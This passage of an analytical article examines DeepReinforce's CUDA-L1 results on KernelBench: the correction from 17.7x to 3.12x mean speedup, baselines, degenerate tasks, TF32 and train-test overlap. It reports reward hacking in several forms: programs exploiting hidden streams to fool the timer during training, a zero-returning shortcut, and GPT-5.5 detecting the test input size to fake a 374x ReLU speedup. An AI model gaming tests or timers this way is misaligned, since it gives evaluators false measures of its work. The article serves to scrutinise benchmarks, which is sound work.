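| 1.4 | −0.55 | −0.55 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| 18 (hacked) | 1.50 | 1.73 | 1.50 | 1.62 |

With group statistics, the three honest programs have almost the same score, so the model learns little about which of them is better. Rolling statistics restore the differences between them. But the hacked program has by far the highest score in either case, so training makes the model more likely to produce it. Clipping limits how much a hack can distort the other programs' scores, but training still favors the hack.

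In a group of four, GRPO's normalisation already keeps every score at or below the square root of 3, about 1.73, however large the measured speedup is. Clipping with group statistics therefore adds almost nothing.

Li and colleagues justify the value of k by saying that a speedup of 1.5 over PyTorch is already significant. But the formula uses k to clip a number of standard deviations, not a speedup. With the rolling statistics in the example, the limit corresponds to a speedup of 1.3 + 1.5 × 0.4 = 1.9, and it would change whenever the statistics changed.

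### The correction

DeepReinforce corrected its results in August 2025. The launch post now contains the corrected figures but still has its original date of 21 July. The Hugging Face page has the old abstract, with a speedup of 17.7 times, above an introduction by the authors with a speedup of 3.12 times.

The largest speedup on the A100 fell from 449 times to 120 times. The mean speedups changed as follows, with the figures for Levels 1 and 2 together calculated from the other published means.

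| Tasks | GPU | Mean speedup, first version | Mean speedup, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 250 | A100 | 17.7 | 3.12 |
| Levels 1 and 2 | A100 | 9.4 | 3.17 |
| Level 3 | A100 | 50.8 | 2.96 |
| All 250 | H100 | 17.8 | 3.85 |
| All 250 | RTX 3090 | 19.0 | 2.51 |
| All 250 | L40 | 16.5 | 3.13 |
| All 250 | H20 | 13.9 | 2.38 |

Level 3 accounts for about two-thirds of the fall in mean speedup on the A100. Its original mean was 50.8, about twice the largest speedup of any Level 3 program in the corrected results (24.9).

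The median over all tasks fell much less than the mean, from 1.81 to 1.42. The corrected medians are 1.28 for Level 1, 1.39 for Level 2 and 1.94 for Level 3. Level 3, which consists of whole networks, still has the highest median but no longer has the highest mean.

The H100 figure is less certain than the others. Li and colleagues give a corrected mean of 2.39 for that GPU in their introduction on Hugging Face, but the paper accepted by ICLR gives 3.85. The two sources agree to within 0.01 for the L40 and the H20.

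It is unclear whether DeepReinforce retrained the model after repairing the timer or only timed the existing programs again. The reply on Hugging Face lists changes to the code and the baselines but no new training. But Li and colleagues write that they found the hacks during their "initial training procedure", which suggests that a later one followed.

If DeepReinforce only retimed the programs, the corrected figure of 3.12 times is the speedup of code from a model trained partly on false rewards, and training with accurate rewards might have produced faster code. In that case, if the hidden streams explain the whole correction, the measured speedups of the 82 affected programs fell by an average of about 44. If DeepReinforce retrained the model, the corrected figure describes a different set of programs, so comparing it with 17.7 does not isolate the effect of the timing fault.

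## What the corrected figure of 3.12 times consists of, and later tests

For the corrected results, Li and colleagues compared CUDA-L1's programs with four versions of the KernelBench reference code: ordinary PyTorch, torch.compile, torch.compile in its reduce-overhead mode, and CUDA Graphs. On the A100, the mean speedup is close to 3 against all four, but the median ranges from 1.20 to 1.72.

| Baseline | Mean speedup | Median speedup | Lower quartile | Programs more than 1% faster |
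|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PyTorch (default) | 3.12 | 1.42 | 1.17 | 226 of 250 |
| torch.compile | 2.77 | 1.72 | 1.14 | 203 of 250 |
| torch.compile, reduce-overhead mode | 2.88 | 1.67 | 1.13 | 200 of 250 |
| CUDA Graphs | 2.81 | 1.20 | 0.954 | 147 of 229 |

The median is higher against torch.compile than against ordinary PyTorch, which is possible only if compiling made some of the reference programs slower. As in the tests by Ouyang and colleagues, the effect is strongest on the single operations of Level 1:

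| Baseline | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PyTorch | 1.28 | 1.39 | 1.94 |
| torch.compile | 1.99 | 1.55 | 1.68 |
| torch.compile, reduce-overhead mode | 2.29 | 1.54 | 1.13 |
| CUDA Graphs | 1.38 | 1.08 | 1.08 |

For the whole networks in Level 3, CUDA-L1's median speedup is 1.94 times over ordinary PyTorch, but only 1.13 times over the reduce-overhead mode and 1.08 times over CUDA Graphs. Both of those baselines reduce the time spent launching kernels. Most of the typical gain on whole networks therefore probably came from reducing launch overhead, which a PyTorch user could have done without CUDA-L1.

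KernelBench has no CUDA Graph versions of its tasks, so Li and colleagues had the language model Claude 4 write them, with up to ten attempts per task. Claude produced working versions for 229 tasks on the A100. CUDA-L1's programs were faster than these versions on 64% of the tasks, and at least a quarter of its programs were more than 4% slower. On an H100, CUDA-L1 was faster on 119 of 222 tasks, with a median speedup of 1.04 times.

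A user could pick the fastest of the four baselines for each task. CUDA-L1's speedup over the fastest baseline cannot be larger than its speedup over CUDA Graphs, so on the tasks with a CUDA Graph version, the median speedup over the fastest baseline would be at most 1.20 times on the A100 and 1.04 times on the H100. Li and colleagues do not report this median.

### How much a few programs add to the mean

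The largest speedup over ordinary PyTorch is 120.3. Without that one program, the mean of the other 249 is

(250 × 3.12 − 120.3) / 249 = 2.65.

The ten largest speedups make up 43% of the sum of all 250, and the other 240 programs have a mean speedup of 1.86 times. Li and colleagues examine three programs in detail, including the two with the largest speedups.

### A program that returns zeros

The 120-times speedup comes from task 83 in Level 2. The reference code applies a 3D convolution and a normalisation, and then does the following:

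1. It takes the minimum of each value and 0, so no value is above 0.
2. It clamps each value to between 0 and 1, which raises every negative value to 0.
3. It applies dropout, which sets randomly chosen values to 0 and rescales the rest.

After step 2, every value is 0 whatever the input was, so dropout changes nothing. CUDA-L1's program checks whether the lower limit is 0. If it is, the program skips the convolution and returns a tensor of zeros that it created at initialisation.

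Li and colleagues tested the program's techniques separately. With only the mathematical shortcut, the program was 29.2 times as fast as the reference code. Without the shortcut, no combination of the other techniques made it faster. The speedup reached 120.9 times only when the program also returned its stored tensor instead of creating a new one. The output has about 26 million numbers, so even filling it with zeros takes time.

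The stored tensor comes close to breaking the rule in DeepReinforce's prompt against reusing results. It is also risky because the published code returns the tensor itself, not a copy, so if a later step modifies the output in place, the next call will return the modified values. If the speedup on this task were 29.2, the mean over all 250 tasks would be 2.76.

Li and colleagues call the discovery "particularly impressive" because most developers would have tried to speed up the convolution. They also misidentify the task as number 38 and describe a transposed convolution, average pooling and a softmax, none of which appear in the code.

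### A one-line multiplication and a recorded LSTM

The 64-times speedup is on the diagonal-matrix task in Level 1. CUDA-L1 found the same shortcut as the model that Ouyang and colleagues had tested, and wrote it as one line of PyTorch:

A.unsqueeze(1) * B

For matrices of 4,096 by 4,096, this reduces the work from about 69 billion multiplications to 17 million. The speedup is much smaller than this 4,096-fold reduction because the program still has to read and write a whole matrix. The program contains no new CUDA code, since PyTorch already has a kernel for this kind of multiplication.

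The third program runs an LSTM 3.4 times as fast as the reference code. It uses a CUDA Graph, stores its data contiguously in memory, and reuses tensors between calls. Li and colleagues tested all eight combinations of these techniques. The CUDA Graph alone gave a speedup of 2.77 times, all three together gave 3.42, and every combination without the CUDA Graph gave 1.00, meaning no speedup. The LSTM computation still uses PyTorch's code.

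As printed, the two LSTM programs return outputs of different shapes. The reference code returns the network's hidden state, while the faster program returns the output of a final linear layer. The faster program would fail a correctness test against the reference, so at least one of them is presumably not the version that Li and colleagues tested.

### Whether the mathematical shortcuts should count

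There is a good case for counting both shortcuts. The task is to produce the same output in less time, and both are correct for any ordinary input of the given shape. Unlike hidden streams, they reduce the GPU's work. Recognising unnecessary work is also useful, because a researcher could easily write the diagonal multiplication in the wasteful way and would benefit from the faster version.

But a network that always returns zeros has no practical use, so Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) excluded task 83 from *KernelBench-Verified*, a stricter version of the benchmark from Meta and Stanford. They ran all 250 reference programs with different random seeds and four kinds of input, and found that the output never changed for tasks 23, 80 and 83 in Level 2. They argue that a speedup on these tasks reflects analysis of the specification, not skill in writing kernels. They kept three other tasks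 that allow large algebraic simplifications, because their output still depends on the input.

This seems a sensible dividing line. It would keep the diagonal multiplication, although that result is weak evidence about CUDA programming. It would remove CUDA-L1's largest and third-largest speedups, 120.3 on task 83 and 31.3 on task 80. Without those two, the Level 2 mean falls from 3.55 to 2.08 and the overall mean from 3.12 to 2.53.

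Earlier revisions of the benchmark had not removed the tasks that return only zeros. According to Zhang and colleagues, KernelBench v0.1 enlarged the tasks, added more varied random inputs and fixed a fault in the LSTM tasks. The ReLU task they used has an input of 4,096 by 393,216 numbers, so they were evidently testing this enlarged version, in which task 83 still returned only zeros.

In September 2025, Sakana AI published robust-kbench, a stricter benchmark that adds a language model to check the generated code. But more thorough correctness tests cannot catch this shortcut, because zero is the right answer for every input. The remedy is to change or drop the task, as METR did in February 2025 with tasks whose output was constant.

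### The same programs on other GPUs

DeepReinforce optimised the programs for the A100, then ran them unchanged on four other types of GPU. All speedups in this table are over ordinary PyTorch, except those in the last column.

| GPU | Mean | Mean without the largest speedup | Median | Programs more than 1% faster | Median over CUDA Graphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 3.12 | 2.65 | 1.42 | 226 | 1.20 |
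| H100 | 3.85 | 2.39 | 1.32 | 218 | 1.04 |
| L40 | 3.13 | 2.41 | 1.31 | 215 | 1.16 |
| H20 | 2.38 | 2.13 | 1.34 | 226 | 1.09 |
| RTX 3090 | 2.51 | 2.06 | 1.18 | 201 | 1.28 |

Most of the programs remain faster than ordinary PyTorch on every GPU, although the typical gain is smaller than on the A100. This is better evidence of portability than the first version of the paper offered, because the timing now includes work on hidden streams. But some of the gains come from skipping a convolution, which would save time on almost any GPU.

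The H100 has the highest mean only because one program had a speedup of 368 times. Without that program, the mean is 2.39, which matches the figure Li and colleagues gave for the H100 on Hugging Face. They may have excluded the program from that figure, which would explain why the two published means differ.

### Training and testing on the same tasks

Li and colleagues trained CUDA-L1 on the same 250 tasks they used to measure its speedup, so the figure of 3.12 times describes the result of an extended search on known problems. This does not make the speedups false, because the model had no list of fast programs to memorise. A program it found through long training on one task is still useful to anyone who needs to run that task.

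The 3.12 figure does not measure how well the model would do on a new problem. Li and colleagues report no results on tasks held out of training, but they write that CUDA-L1 can "extend the acquired CUDA reasoning abilities to unseen kernels", and the abstract on the paper's ICLR page makes a similar claim about "new kernels". The tests on other GPUs use the same programs for the same tasks, so they do not measure performance on new problems either.

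For this reason, CUDA-L1's speedup of 3.12 times is not comparable with Kevin's 1.10 times, which the Kevin team measured on tasks held out of training. DeepReinforce could have trained the model on 200 tasks and tested it on the other 50, giving each method the same number of attempts.

### A rerun by a competitor

A team at Baidu reran some of CUDA-L1's published programs in October 2025. Their paper, *The FM Agent* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025), describes a system that uses evolutionary search with a frozen model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. They compared it with CUDA-L1 and Sakana's AI CUDA Engineer on a selection of Level 3 tasks, running all the programs on an A100 with torch.compile as the baseline. They also reduced the permitted numerical error from 0.01 to 0.0001.

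FM Agent ran 2.08 to 20.77 times as fast as torch.compile, and the Baidu team reports that FM Agent consistently beat the earlier systems. The team gives CUDA-L1's results only in a chart. In DeepReinforce's own results, the largest Level 3 speedup over torch.compile is 8.57 times.

The rerun is useful because the Baidu team tested the actual programs instead of quoting published scores. But the team was a competitor and chose the tasks, which covered only part of one level, so the rerun can't confirm or refute the average speedup of 3.12 times. It suggests that search with a strong frozen model can outperform a weaker model trained with reinforcement learning, at least on some tasks.

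### The effect of the precision setting

TF32 may also inflate speedups. In this mode, NVIDIA GPUs from the A100's generation onward round the inputs of 32-bit matrix multiplications so that they can use Tensor Cores, circuits that multiply small blocks of numbers very quickly. Zhang and colleagues put the gain at up to eightfold for large matrix multiplications. A PyTorch user can turn TF32 on with one line of code, but KernelBench's standard baseline leaves it off, so a generated program that turns it on can look much faster without containing a better kernel.

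Zhang and colleagues tested seven general-purpose models on an H200 GPU, but not CUDA-L1. They turned TF32 on for the reference code and added hidden tests with larger, smaller and negative inputs. The geometric mean speedup of the best model, GPT-5.5, fell from 1.43 to 0.88, which is slower than PyTorch. On Level 2, the change of baseline alone lowered its speedup from 1.67 to 0.88.

The hidden tests mattered more on Level 1. The ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero, but KernelBench's standard input for it contains no negative numbers, so returning the input unchanged gives the correct output. GPT-5.5 wrote a program that did this when it recognised the size of the test input, for an apparent speedup of 374 times.

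These results do not show how far CUDA-L1's figure would fall. The models had only five attempts at each task and no feedback, whereas DeepReinforce trained its model on the tasks. But two of CUDA-L1's ten largest speedups are on plain matrix multiplications: 24.9 times for tall, narrow matrices and 14.4 times for symmetric ones. PyTorch already uses NVIDIA's tuned library for such work, so gains of this size need an explanation. TF32 could account for part of them. Li and colleagues discuss neither program in their case studies, and they report no comparison with TF32 enabled in the reference code.

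### LLM4LLM and the use of published scores

*LLM4LLM* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) includes CUDA-L1 in a comparison of kernel-writing systems on Level 2. For the A100, it lists a mean speedup of 3.55, with 100% of the programs working and 98% of them running faster than PyTorch. All three figures are identical to DeepReinforce's own, so they were almost certainly copied and do not independently confirm its results.

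The H100 entry is harder to interpret. Zeng and colleagues list a mean of 6.64 and a success rate of 96%, but Li and colleagues report that all 250 programs worked on that GPU. The mean, at least, is plausible if the program with the 368-times speedup is in Level 2, where it alone would add 3.68 to it.

LLM4LLM is an agent that compiles, times and revises its kernels over many rounds. Its mean speedup on the A100 is 22.2, about six times CUDA-L1's, but its geometric mean is 2.75. Zeng and colleagues list no geometric mean for CUDA-L1, so readers cannot tell from their table which system does better on a typical task.

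They also found that a kernel can run faster in a separate test and still slow down the model that uses it. In one example, they optimised a convolution layer that had to fetch its input from the GPU's main memory when tested alone. In the full network, the previous layer had just left that input in the cache, so the optimisation no longer helped and the network ran slower. KernelBench times each task separately, so none of CUDA-L1's speedups measure the effect on a larger program.

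### The cuDNN claim and CUDA-L2

The abstract on the paper's preprint page also includes a claim of an average speedup of 7.72 times over cuDNN, NVIDIA's library of neural network kernels. The ICLR abstract omits this claim, and the paper's results tables contain no comparison with cuDNN. The figure is also hard to reconcile with CUDA-L1's mean speedup of 3.12 times over ordinary PyTorch, because ordinary PyTorch already uses cuDNN for many convolutions.

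In December 2025 the same team published CUDA-L2, which used NVIDIA's matrix library cuBLAS as its baseline. cuBLAS is harder to beat than KernelBench's reference code because NVIDIA's engineers have already tuned it, leaving much less unnecessary work to remove.
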